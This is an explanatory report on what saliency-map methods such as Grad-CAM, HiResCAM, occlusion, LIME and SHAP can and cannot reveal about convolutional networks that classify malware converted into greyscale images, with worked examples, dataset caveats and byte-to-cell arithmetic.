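# What saliency maps can and cannot show about image-based malware detectors

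## Malware images and the detectors trained on them

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data, locking files for ransom, or giving an outsider control of a machine. One way to recognise it without running it is to turn the program file into a picture. A file is a sequence of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255, and a grey pixel is also a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so the conversion is mostly a matter of laying the bytes out in rows. The result is called a malware image, and the kind of neural network that classifies photographs can learn to classify these images too.

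Later work in this area follows the approach of Nataraj, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2011) in *Malware Images*. They observed that files from one malware family, a group with a common code base or origin, look alike as pictures, while different families tend to look different. In the paper's slides, Nataraj explains that malware writers mostly produce new variants by changing small parts of old source code, which leaves the overall picture intact. The method also spares the analyst the laborious work of running the file or disassembling it, that is, translating its machine code back into readable instructions.

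Later researchers added several kinds of saliency map, which score each region of the image by its contribution to the network's output. To interpret these maps, a reader needs some idea of what the regions contain.

### Inside a program file

Most of this research concerns Windows programs, which use the Portable Executable format (Microsoft, 2017). The file opens with a tiny program for the old operating system MS-DOS that only prints "This program cannot be run in DOS mode". Next comes a four-byte signature, made up of the letters "PE" and two zero bytes. The headers follow, which include the type of machine, the number of sections and the date of creation, and then a table of the sections.

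The sections make up the body of the file. In Microsoft's list of section names, .text holds code by default, .data holds variables that the program can change, and .rdata holds constants such as strings of text. A section named .rsrc usually holds resources such as icons and dialog boxes. These names are only a convention. Windows ignores them, according to *Windows Portable Executable* (Ochsenmeier, 2024), so a malware writer can put code under a misleading name. Runs of zero bytes often pad the end of a section, because the next one has to start at a multiple of a set number of bytes.

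A file can also contain data after its last section, called an overlay, which Windows does not load into memory with the rest. Installers often store the files they install there, and a digital signature also sits near the end of the file, so an overlay is not in itself a sign of malice. The image includes all of this data, and an icon or a block of padding takes up as many pixels per byte as the code does.

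### From bytes to pixels

In hexadecimal, the base-16 notation that programmers use for bytes, the signature is 50 45 00 00. In decimal that is 80, 69, 0 and 0: two dark grey pixels and two black ones. The letters "This" from the MS-DOS message are 84, 104, 105 and 115, all middling greys. If these eight bytes made up a whole file, and the picture were four pixels wide, it would look like this:

| | | | |
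|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 69 | 0 | 0 |
| 84 | 104 | 105 | 115 |

Real malware images are wider. Nataraj and colleagues set the width according to the file's size, and the height is the number of rows needed to hold all the bytes.

| File size | Image width in pixels |
|---|---|
| under 10 kB | 32 |
| 10–30 kB | 64 |
| 30–60 kB | 128 |
| 60–100 kB | 256 |
| 100–200 kB | 384 |
| 200–500 kB | 512 |
| 500–1,000 kB | 768 |
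| over 1,000 kB | 1,024 |

With bytes, rows and columns numbered from zero, byte *n* becomes the pixel in row ⌊*n*/*w*⌋ and column *n* mod *w*, where *w* is the image width. A 50 kB file (51,200 bytes) becomes an image 128 pixels wide and 400 high. Adjacent pixels in a row are adjacent bytes in the file, but a pixel and the one directly below it are 128 bytes apart.

Nataraj chose these widths through what the slides call "visual experiments", and the UCSB Vision Research Lab's *Signal Processing for Malware Analysis* acknowledges that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. With these widths, when a program grows from 59 to 61 kB, its image doubles in width, and vertical stripes that came from bytes lining up every 128 places may change or vanish, although the code is nearly the same.

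The parts of a file are often easy to tell apart in its image. Zero padding is solid black, text is a fairly even grey band, and code is a mottled band. Compressed data looks like television static because every byte value occurs about equally often. This report uses "texture" for such local statistics, which stay much the same when the exact bytes or their positions change. For example, inserting ten bytes near the start of a file shifts every later pixel by ten places but barely changes the texture.

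### Resizing, and what the network does

Networks built for photographs usually take an input of fixed size, very often 224 by 224 pixels. A file of 1,024 kB makes a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so after shrinking, each pixel stands for about 21 bytes. Those bytes come from four or five separate rows, whose starting points are 1,024 bytes apart in the file. Some resizing methods average the bytes, and others keep one and discard the rest. A short, exact byte sequence like those that traditional antivirus signatures match is therefore unlikely to survive. Resizing can also stretch the pictures made from small files. A 20 kB file makes a picture 64 pixels wide and 320 high, which resizing stretches to three and a half times its width while reducing its height.

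Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026), in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, instead crop each file to its first 50,176 bytes (49 kB). This keeps one byte per pixel but discards the rest of the file, which is about 95 percent of the contents for the 1,024 kB file.

The usual classifier is a convolutional network. Its first layer slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. Each of the following layers does the same to the previous layer's output, with steps in between that shrink that output, so later layers respond to larger and more complex patterns. The last layer turns the result into a score for each class. Training adjusts the filters until the scores agree with the labels on a set of examples. Because the same filter passes over every part of the image, these networks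 are good at detecting a texture wherever it occurs, although the later layers can also retain some rough information about position.

Image-based malware detectors relied on texture before they used neural networks. Nataraj and colleagues described each image with 320 numbers from a texture measure that computer-vision researchers used to tell coasts from forests and streets. They then assigned each new file to the family of its nearest neighbours among known files. Many later detectors start with a network already trained on photographs and adjust it on malware.

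### Packing

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a small routine that restores it when it runs. Legitimate developers use packers to save space, and malware writers use them to hide code from scanners. In an image of a packed program, noise replaces much of the original layout, and the small restoring routine appears next to it. When a saliency map highlights part of the noise, the highlighted bytes contain the program's code only in compressed or encrypted form, if they contain code at all.

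Family resemblance in malware images can survive packing. Nataraj calls it a common misconception that all files from one packer look the same, and describes a test in which researchers put malware from 11 families through three packers. They treated each combination of family and packer as a separate class, which made 44 classes with the unpacked originals. The classifier confused only versions of the same family, mainly where the packer had compressed the files very little. But it had labelled examples of every combination to compare against, which is much easier than classifying files from a packer it has not seen, and accuracy can fall sharply on packed files.

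### Detection and family classification

Detection separates malicious files from benign ones, while family classification assigns a malicious file to a known group. The two tasks require different evidence, although papers on malware images often mention them together and a saliency map looks the same for either.

Bálik, Jureček and Stamp (2025), in *RawMal-TF*, define a malware family by a common code base, development origin or toolkit. They contrast it with a malware type, such as worm or ransomware, which describes what the program does. A family label therefore describes where a program came from. If every member of a family has the same icon or was built with the same compiler, that feature is a good reason to assign a file to the family, but it tells an analyst nothing about harm. Every file in the comparison is malicious, so the network doesn't have to learn to distinguish malicious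 files from benign ones.

A detector must also classify benign files, and for that task the same icon or compiler trace may be a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but would fail once its accidental link to the label is broken. The risk depends largely on where the benign files come from. Bálik and colleagues trained detectors on ordinary file features, without images, and reached 98.98 percent on the malware they had sorted by family. Their malware dates from 2023 to 2025, their benign examples come from a 2018 collection, and the features include the creation date in the header. A model could do well on such data by telling old files from new. It is unknown whether theirs did, and the score cannot rule it out.

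The same worry applies to images. *HilEnT* (2026) used a well-known Microsoft malware set that contains no benign programs, so it took those from a separate collection. The Microsoft files lack their headers. Unless an experimenter also strips the headers from the benign files, a detector could separate the two groups using only the top few rows of the image.

### Four datasets

Most of the experiments on saliency maps use one or more of four collections. Nataraj and colleagues made Malimg for their 2011 paper. Microsoft released BIG 2015 for a public competition, and *Microsoft Malware Classification Challenge* (Ronen, Radu and colleagues, 2018) describes the collection. In *Through the Static* (2025), Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti built VX-Zoo because these two older sets were becoming outdated. Bálik and colleagues created the fourth collection, RawMal-TF.

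| Dataset | Families | Files | Age of the files | Accuracy of image networks on families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malimg | 25 | about 9,400 | 2011 or earlier | 0.975–0.990 |
| BIG 2015 | 9 | 10,868 with labels | 2015 or earlier | 0.965–0.985 |
| VX-Zoo | 15 | 15,659 | 2015–2022 | 0.940–0.969 |
| RawMal-TF (family part) | 17 | 44,607 | 2023–2025 | 0.433–0.688 |

The first three ranges come from Brosolo and colleagues, who retrained six published networks on each set. The last comes from Bhavikatti and Stamp, who trained one network on images made from bytes in eight ways.

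Each dataset has quirks that affect how to read a saliency map. In Malimg, a single family, Allaple.A, supplies 2,949 images, nearly a third of the total. The files in BIG 2015 have no headers, so a bright strip along the top cannot be a header, as it might be in other datasets. One of the nine BIG 2015 families, Obfuscator.ACY, covers any kind of obfuscated malware, so the label indicates that a file is obfuscated, not that it shares an origin with the others. Some BIG 2015 files also contain question marks in place of bytes. A few contain nothing else, and papers such as *High-resolution Image-based Malware Classification using Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) exclude these, which is why they count 10,860 files.

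Roughly nine in ten VX-Zoo files are packed, but the share varies by family, from 100 percent in families such as Lamer and Wabot to 5 percent in WBNA and zero in VB. A network could therefore narrow down the family a good deal just by detecting the static that packing produces in the image. The RawMal-TF labels have a different weakness. Bálik and colleagues took them from the file names, and some of the names are broad. Crypt, for example, is a generic label for a kind of encrypting program.

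### How good the detectors are

Scores on the older sets are close to perfect. Nataraj and colleagues reported 98 percent in 2011, and the highest figure for Malimg in *Malware Classification from Binary Images Using Machine Learning A Review* (2026), which covers 69 studies, is 99.97 percent. A high overall score can hide complete failure on a small family. The system in *ThreatVisionAI* (Taylor and BusiReddyGari, 2026) scored 98.01 percent on Malimg but assigned all 12 test files from the family Autorun.K to another family, Yuner.A. These errors barely lowered the overall score because the test set had 957 files.

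Scores on RawMal-TF are much lower than on Malimg, ranging from 0.433 to 0.688, with plain grey images at 0.592. Some of the gap comes from the test setup. Bhavikatti and Stamp took exactly 1,000 files from each family, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would score 6 percent, whereas it could score 31 percent on Malimg. They also cropped the files, as described above. The families seem to be hard to separate by any static method, since Bálik and colleagues got only about 73.4 percent using features not based on images. Brosolo and colleagues give a fairer hint of how much newer and more heavily packed files lower performance. Their six networks each scored between two and four percentage points lower on VX-Zoo than on Malimg. I can't confidently attribute the rest of the gap to age alone, but 99 percent on Malimg is clearly a poor guide to performance on current malware.

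The largest published test of detection is STAMINA, a joint study by Microsoft and Intel. Microsoft (2020) reports 99.07 percent accuracy on 2.2 million files, with a false-positive rate of 2.58 percent. On a computer with 10,000 clean program files, that rate would produce 258 false alarms. With the rate held to 0.1 percent, or ten false alarms, the system caught 87.05 percent of the malware. It did worse on large programs because their images had to be resized.

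STAMINA was a research project, and Microsoft described running such models on customers' machines only as a future aim. No commercial antivirus product is publicly known to classify files by their images, though vendors rarely publish the details of their detectors. The nearest thing to a working service is SARVAM, a search engine for malware images that the UCSB Vision Research Lab opened to the public in 2012. It finds the closest matches to an uploaded file among more than 7 million samples, and the user decides whether the file is malware.

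### Three questions about a bright region

Nataraj acknowledged from the start that the image "does not give much information about the actual behavior of the malware" beyond the label that antivirus software had already supplied. A saliency map over the same image can seem to supply that information, because it marks a location in the file. Whether that location contains malicious code that the network has found depends on three separate questions.

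1. Did the model use the region? If a map highlights a program's icon, the score should normally change when an experimenter replaces the icon.
2. Which property of the region did it use: the exact bytes, the texture or the position? A highlighted block of compressed data may matter for its particular bytes, for looking like static, or for lying near the bottom of the picture.
3. Does that property come from harmful behaviour? The static that a packer leaves is a build trace, and harmless packed programs have it too, whereas the instructions that encrypt a victim's documents are there because of the harm they do.

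## How saliency maps are computed

How far a saliency map can settle these questions depends on how it is computed. Studies of malware images mainly use Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, ScoreCAM, occlusion maps, LIME and SHAP. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM use quantities from inside the network, while the other four run the network again on altered copies of the image. Some of these methods test counterfactuals, meaning what the output would have been if part of the image had been different, while others only appear to.

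Every method explains the network's output for a particular class, either the raw score or the probability that the softmax function calculates from the scores. Researchers usually map the class that the network predicted, but Bhavikatti and Stamp mapped the correct family. Their network misclassified 41 percent of the plain grey test images, and for those images such a map explains a class that the network did not predict.

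### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

The last convolutional layer outputs a stack of small grids, called channels. In the networks mapped by Bhavikatti and Stamp and by Brosolo and colleagues, each grid has 7 by 7 cells. The number in a cell, its activation, measures how strongly a learned pattern is present in the corresponding part of the image. Each activation also has a gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as that activation alone increases.

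*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the method of the same name, which combines activations and gradients into one coarse map. Write A(k, i, j) for the activation of channel k in row i and column j, g(k, i, j) for its gradient, and Z for the number of cells in a grid. The first step averages the gradients of each channel to get one weight per channel:

α(k) = (1/Z) × Σ g(k, i, j), summed over all cells (i, j)

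The second step multiplies each channel by its weight and adds the channels together:

Grad-CAM(i, j) = ReLU( Σ α(k) × A(k, i, j) ), summed over all channels k

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The software then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1 and stretches it over the image.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

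HiResCAM(i, j) = ReLU( Σ g(k, i, j) × A(k, i, j) ), summed over all channels k

The final ReLU and rescaling affect how to read either map. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a dark cell may be one that the network used as evidence against the class. Rescaling always gives the brightest cell the value 1, however little it contributed to the score, so brightness cannot be compared between files.

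### A worked example

In a simple example, a layer has one channel of 2 by 2 cells, and the class score is the sum of each activation times its gradient.

| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Product | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 4 − 2 = 2. The gradients average (1 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0, so Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by zero and produces a blank map. HiResCAM assigns 4 to the top-left cell, and setting that cell's activation to zero would lower the score by exactly 4, from 2 to −2. In this network, a cell's HiResCAM value is the amount the score would fall if the activations in that cell were zero.

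Grad-CAM can also mark the wrong cell. If the top-left gradient is 3 instead of 1, the average becomes 0.5. Grad-CAM then gives the top-left cell 2 and the bottom-right cell 1, so the bottom-right cell appears at half brightness although it lowers the score. A single gradient measures how the score would respond to a tiny change in one activation. Because Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the grid, its values generally don't measure the response to any change.

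Draelos and Carin found the same effect in real images. They showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps, and for most kinds of object the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be larger. In chest scans, Grad-CAM made it look as if a network had predicted lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs. A doctor would notice that a highlight on the heart is odd, but an analyst looking at a malware image can't make the same check, because nobody knows in advance where the evidence should be.

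### When the two methods must agree

Many networks reduce each channel to its average before the final layers, a step called global average pooling. Let a(k) be the average of channel k, and s the class score. Raising one activation by a small amount raises the average by 1/Z of that amount, and the score depends on the activation only through the average. The chain rule then gives

g(k, i, j) = (1/Z) × ∂s/∂a(k)

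The right-hand side contains neither i nor j, so the gradient is the same at every position in the channel. The weight α(k) is the average of these gradients, so it equals g(k, i, j), and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map.

Draelos and Carin proved this for networks with a single fully connected layer after the pooling, and they name ResNets and DenseNets as examples. Each output of a fully connected layer is a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs. The derivation above holds for any number of layers after the pooling, because it requires only that the score depend on the channels through their averages.

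This explains why Bhavikatti and Stamp found almost no difference between the two methods on malware images. On maps that run from 0 to 1, the mean difference was 4 × 10⁻⁸ and the maximum was 3 × 10⁻⁷. The methods agree because the network pools the last convolutional layer before its two fully connected layers. The remaining differences are about the size of the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic, which is up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for a single number near 1. Bhavikatti and Stamp attribute the agreement to the small 7 by 7 grid, but the methods disagree completely in the worked example, where the grid is even smaller. The malware comparison could not have shown a difference between the methods on this network, so it is not evidence about which one works better on malware.

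In *Through the Static*, Brosolo and colleagues report that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce different results. They averaged the maps for each family and measured how closely pairs of networks agreed, using an image-similarity score with a maximum of 1 per family. For DenseNet121 and ResNet50 on VX-Zoo, the combined figure was 3.357 with Grad-CAM and 2.925 with HiResCAM. The paper describes these figures as averages, but values above 1 must be sums or something similar. In their standard forms, both networks end in global average pooling, which would make the two figures equal.

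Brosolo and colleagues do not state what followed the last convolutional layer in their versions of these networks. They may have replaced the pooling, which would allow a genuine difference between the two kinds of map, or they may have processed the maps differently, for example by removing negative values from only one kind. Their conclusion that HiResCAM is the better method for malware images depends on this missing detail, at least for the networks that normally use pooling there.

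### What HiResCAM's guarantee covers

Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM highlights exactly the locations that raise the class score when the map comes from the last convolutional layer and only one fully connected layer follows it. In such a network, the score is a constant plus the sum of each activation times a fixed weight, and the score's gradient with respect to each activation is that weight. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its gradient and adds the products at each location, so the map shows how much each location contributes to the score.

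In their experiment on everyday photographs, they report zero error for HiResCAM on all 20 kinds of object and a positive error for Grad-CAM on every one. But they define the correct answer by the same terms that HiResCAM displays, so its zero error follows from the proof, and the experiment adds less than it may seem to.

With two or more fully connected layers, the guarantee no longer applies. The layers between the activations and the score usually contain ReLU steps, so removing a cell can switch some of their units on or off and change the effect of the other cells. The gradient still describes tiny changes correctly, but gradient times activation may not equal the effect of removing the cell.

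| What follows the last convolutional layer | Same map from both methods? | Guarantee holds for HiResCAM? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fully connected layer | Not in general | Yes | Test networks of Draelos and Carin |
| Pooling, then one fully connected layer | Yes | Yes | Standard ResNet and DenseNet |
| Pooling, then two fully connected layers | Yes | No | Bhavikatti and Stamp |
| Two fully connected layers | Not in general | No | The network described next |

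In *The Road Less Traveled*, Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti (2025) built their own network for malware images. It has three convolutional blocks, whose output goes without global pooling into two fully connected layers of 1,024 and 256 units, followed by a final softmax. They computed its saliency maps with HiResCAM, but neither their maps nor those of Bhavikatti and Stamp have the guarantee that makes HiResCAM attractive.

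Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to cells of the last layer, not to pixels. When the software stretches the map over the image, each cell covers a small patch, but the cell's activation usually depends on a much larger part of the image. Setting a cell to zero is therefore different from erasing the bytes under the bright spot.

### ScoreCAM

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) keeps Grad-CAM's weighted sum of channels but obtains the weights without gradients. For each channel, it enlarges the channel to the size of the image, scales its values to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by them, which leaves the image visible only where that channel is active. It then runs the network on this masked image and uses the score for the class to determine the channel's weight. ResNet50 has 2,048 channels in its last convolutional layer, so one map takes about two thousand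 runs of the network. *FD-CAM* (2022) combines weights of this kind with gradient-based ones.

Each run measures the score the network gives when its input is limited to the areas where one channel is active. This score applies to the channel as a whole, so if a channel is active both in the header and in a block of compressed data, both areas get the same weight, even if the header alone produced the high score.

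### Occlusion maps

The most direct method is to cover part of the image and check how the classifier's output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes moving a grey square across a photograph and recording the classifier's output at each position to find out whether the network had located the object or was relying on its surroundings.

The version of occlusion in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) first records the probability *p* for the original image. For each position of the square, it records a new probability *q* and adds 1 − *q*/*p* to the score of every pixel under the square. If the square lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, each pixel under it gains about 0.67. Finally, the method divides each score by the sum of all the scores.

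An occlusion map shows how much the network's output would change if a filler replaced each patch of the input. The result can depend on the filler. A grey square is plainly foreign in a photograph, but in a malware image a black square is a run of zero bytes in each row it crosses, which looks like ordinary padding, and a mid-grey square is the byte 128 repeated. The network may respond to the new padding as well as to the loss of the original bytes.

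The method can also miss evidence that occurs twice. Suppose a file has two blocks of static and either one is enough for the network to recognise the family. Covering one block leaves the other in place, so the probability stays the same and both blocks appear dark on the map.

### LIME

LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, covers many regions at once and uses statistics to separate their effects. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) divides the image version into three steps:

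1. A segmentation algorithm divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar values.
2. The software makes many copies of the image, covers a random set of superpixels in each, and runs the network on all of them.
3. It fits a linear model that predicts the score from a list of which superpixels were visible, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficient of each superpixel becomes its importance.

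A coefficient measures how much showing a superpixel raises the score, on average, across many random selections of the others. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used the default settings of 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies, which cover a small fraction of the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible selections. A second run with different random copies can therefore give somewhat different coefficients.

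Segmentation is a particular problem for malware images. Superpixels in a photograph tend to follow the edges of objects, but compressed data has no such edges. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which worked with medical images and ordinary photographs, found that noise can greatly disturb how superpixels form and so change which areas LIME marks as relevant. Static in a malware image is extreme noise. A superpixel can also join pixels in adjacent rows that are hundreds of bytes apart in the file.

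### SHAP

SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. The players here are regions of the image and the payout is the network's output. Let v(S) be the output when only the regions in the set S are visible, and d the number of regions. The share of region i, its Shapley value, is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S without i

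The second bracket is the change in output from adding region i to the regions already visible. The factorials make the sum an average over every possible order of uncovering the regions one by one.

SHAP and occlusion give different results for the file with two blocks of static. Suppose the probability is 0.1 with both blocks hidden and 0.9 with either or both visible. Whichever block appears first raises the probability by 0.8, and the other adds nothing. Each block comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.4, while an occlusion map gives both zero. Both results are correct, because occlusion measures the effect of hiding one block while the other stays visible, and SHAP divides the 0.8 rise that the two blocks produce together.

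Duplicate evidence may be one reason why maps of the same network can disagree. In *The Road Less Traveled*, HiResCAM marked the top and bottom of images from the Elkern family, while the occlusion maps showed no discernible region. Duplicate evidence would produce that pattern, but Brosolo and colleagues did not test for it.

Exact Shapley values require the output for every possible set of regions, so the software estimates them. Kernel SHAP fits a linear model, as LIME does, but weights the copies differently. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) gives the weight of a copy with *k* of *M* regions visible as proportional to (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* regions out of *M*. With ten regions, a copy that shows one or nine of them gets 70 times the weight of a copy that shows five.

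SHAP also needs a rule for filling in hidden regions, and the choice of rule affects the result. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) examines two rules for detectors that use tables of file features, such as byte counts and header fields, instead of images. The interventional rule fills in hidden features with values taken at random from other files. Since the features of a real program depend on one another, this creates combinations that no real file would have. The conditional rule fills in values that are typical of files with the same visible features, but it can give credit to a feature the model never uses because that feature predicts one the model does use. Under this rule, if *m* features carry identical information and the model uses only one of them, each gets 1/*m* of the credit.

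Their experiment is less convincing than their proofs. They added a copy of each of 20 features to a detector's data, and the original features lost 49.5 percent of their credit, compared with a predicted 50 percent. But they explain the details of this result by how the detectors choose between originals and copies during training. A detector trained with the copies may actually use them, in which case the copies deserve some of the credit.

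Image software generally blocks out groups of pixels instead of drawing replacements from other files, so the proof about unused features doesn't directly apply. Unrealistic inputs are still a problem, as they are for occlusion maps, LIME and ScoreCAM.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a paper that the journal *PNAS* published in 2024, set a general limit on SHAP and on a related method, Integrated Gradients. Their theorem applies to any method with two properties:

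- **Completeness:** the values of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline, such as an all-black image or the training data.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, the value of each feature depends only on its own function.

The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values of the feature outside the small range the user is asking about, and that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption. The proof uses continuous inputs, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values, so the theorem also applies to the 256 grey levels of a malware image.

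Suppose a user looks at a feature's value to decide whether small changes to that feature affect the output. According to the theorem, no rule for deciding this from the value can guarantee better results than random guessing across all possible models.

A one-pixel example shows why a pixel's attribution may not reflect how sensitive a model is to small changes in that pixel. Suppose the pixel's value is 100 and the baseline is black, or 0. Model A outputs 0.5 for every value from 90 to 110. Model B's output rises from 0.1 at 90 to 0.9 at 110 and is 0.5 at 100. These outputs don't determine what either model outputs for a black pixel, so suppose both output 0.5 there. By completeness, the pixel's attribution is the output at 100 minus the output at 0, which is zero for both models. Yet small changes to the pixel have no effect on model A's output and a large effect on model B's. If model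 A instead output 0 for a black pixel, the attribution would be 0.5, even though the model's behavior near 100 would be the same. Linearity extends the argument to whole images because it allows the same construction with a model that uses only one of many pixels.

This worst-case result means that a SHAP map alone cannot rule out the alternative, not that a particular map is wrong. The problem also occurs outside contrived cases. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the SHAP value has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models in one very simple polynomial family.

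The theorem does not cover LIME or plain gradients, but those methods also did badly on images in the accompanying experiments. For each of three standard image collections, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks, varied sampled pixels by up to 10 percent of their range, and checked whether the attribution values predicted the effect on the output. The predictions from every method they tried were close to random guessing. They did not try Grad-CAM or HiResCAM, and they tested single pixels instead of regions, so the result is stronger evidence against relying on the fine detail in a malware map than against relying on its broad areas.

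Their remedy is to test the model directly by changing the input many times and recording the output. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 percent of the models that respond to a 5 percent change in any of 10 pixels, with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly. Masking tests apply the same principle to whole regions.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining, and complete, by which they mean that it ranks every feature without ties. If two features carry the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on the first, and an equally accurate run may produce one that relies on the second, so a faithful ranking has to change with the model. The researchers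 propose averaging over at least 25 models and accepting ties.

They study a feature's overall importance in a model, mostly with tables of data, whereas a saliency map concerns one image. Their reasoning still applies to malware images, where a packer may leave traces in the header, the section table and the static-like regions of the same file. Two detectors with the same accuracy could highlight different traces in that file, and both maps could be right. An analyst who saw only one map might think its bright region was the feature that distinguishes the family.

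### Why a bright region does not name a property

All six methods produce one number for each location, and that number could come from any property of the bytes there. Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and ScoreCAM discard the information about which property it was when they add the channels together. One channel may respond to static and another to rows of text, but a contribution of 4 from either makes the cell equally bright. Looking at the channels separately would help only if someone had already worked out what each responds to.

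Occlusion maps, LIME and SHAP cannot show which property of a region affected the score, because the filler that covers the region replaces every property at once. For example, a black square over a block of code removes the exact instructions, the mottled texture and the average brightness together, so any of the three could have caused a drop in the score.

The network's design partly indicates whether a texture's position can affect the classification. When global average pooling follows the last convolutional layer, the final layers give every cell in a channel the same weight. Position can then matter only through what the earlier layers detect, for instance near the edges of the image. A network without this pooling can learn a separate weight for each cell, so the same texture may raise a malware family's score at the bottom of the image and lower it at the top.

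To identify which property of a highlighted region affects the network's score, an experimenter has to change one property and keep the others fixed. For example, shuffling the bytes within a highlighted block destroys every instruction in it but keeps the count of each byte value the same. If the score barely changes, the network did not depend on the code in that block being intact.

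## Tracing a highlighted region back to bytes and code

An analyst has to work out which bytes a highlighted region covers and what those bytes do before shuffling them or judging whether the highlight makes sense. In a photograph of a dog, a viewer can see whether the map marks the dog or the sofa, but a mottled grey band in a malware image could be code that encrypts documents, a library that the compiler added, or both, and even an expert can't tell by looking.

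Because an analyst cannot interpret a highlighted region by eye, they need a way to convert positions on the map into positions in the file, and ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what is at those positions. Without these, the interpretation depends on who is looking at the map. Brosolo and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting heatmaps is subjective. Even with both, an analyst learns only whether the highlight falls on malicious code, not whether the network used that code.

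### Which bytes a cell covers

Take again the file of 1,024 kB, or 1,048,576 bytes, whose picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels shrinks to 224 by 224. The network's last convolutional layer then divides it into 7 by 7 cells. In the original picture, each cell is 1,024/7 ≈ 146.3 pixels wide and equally high, so it covers

146.3 × 146.3 ≈ 21,400 bytes.

Those bytes are not contiguous in the file. The cell covers 146 bytes of one row, skips the 878 bytes that belong to the other six cells, covers 146 bytes of the next row, and so on. It therefore consists of about 146 pieces of 146 bytes, spread over nearly 150,000 bytes. At three or four bytes per machine instruction, each piece has room for about 40 instructions. Any function longer than 1,024 bytes passes through all seven cells in a row of the grid, so a single bright cell covers only parts of it.

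A bright cell's vertical position is more informative than its horizontal position, because a large file section spans the full width of the image. Each row of cells covers one seventh of the file, here about 150,000 bytes.

The size of these cells is a problem for the claim that a map "highlights the header". A typical Windows program has about 1,000 bytes of headers, which fill a single row of pixels in this picture and less than a quarter of a row after shrinking. They make up 0.7 percent of the top row of cells. The rest is whatever follows them, often the beginning of the program's code. We would expect a bright top row from a network that uses the headers, but also from one that ignores them and uses the first 149,000 bytes of code.

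The claim is easier to defend for small files. Rietveldt (2026), in *Classifying Packed Malware with Convolutional Neural Networks*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used Windows programs that were mostly around 20 kB. The cropped files of Bhavikatti and Stamp make pictures 224 pixels wide. The same arithmetic gives very different results for the three cases:

| Picture | One cell | Top row of cells | Share of the top row that a 1,024-byte header fills |
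|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 bytes, 1,024 wide | 146 pieces of 146 bytes | 149,797 bytes | 0.7% |
| 50,176 bytes, 224 wide | 32 pieces of 32 bytes | 7,168 bytes | 14% |
| 20,480 bytes, 64 wide | 46 pieces of 9 bytes | 2,926 bytes | 35% |

Even in the smallest file, about two thirds of the top row is something other than the header.

### Blurred edges

These figures count only the bytes directly beneath a cell, but the cell's activation depends on a larger part of the image, called its receptive field. Every convolutional layer enlarges this field, and Rietveldt's network, ResNet-18, has 17 of them and a pooling step on the main path to its last grid. Their combined filter sizes and step lengths give a receptive field 435 pixels wide, almost twice the width of the image. A cell can therefore respond to bytes almost anywhere in the file. The centre of the field usually has the most influence,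 but the map does not show how far away the decisive bytes were.

The smooth shading on a finished map comes from interpolation. The software usually stretches the 49 numbers over the whole image by giving each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest cells. One bright cell therefore fades out over a patch twice its width and height. In the one-megabyte example, this patch covers about 86,000 bytes, four times as many as the cell. Its rounded outline can look like an object's, but interpolation adds no information to the 49 numbers.

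Rietveldt stretched the maps back to the size of the original images and averaged the brightness within each file section. Rietveldt warned that interpolation makes the values unreliable for small sections such as the header, whose score comes mostly from neighbouring sections.

Mapping an earlier layer gives a finer grid. The first block of ResNet-18 produces 56 by 56 cells, so the top row covers one fifty-sixth of the file. For the one-megabyte file, that is still 18,725 bytes, about 18 times the size of the header. The finer map is also less directly tied to the score, because many later layers transform these activations before the network calculates it.

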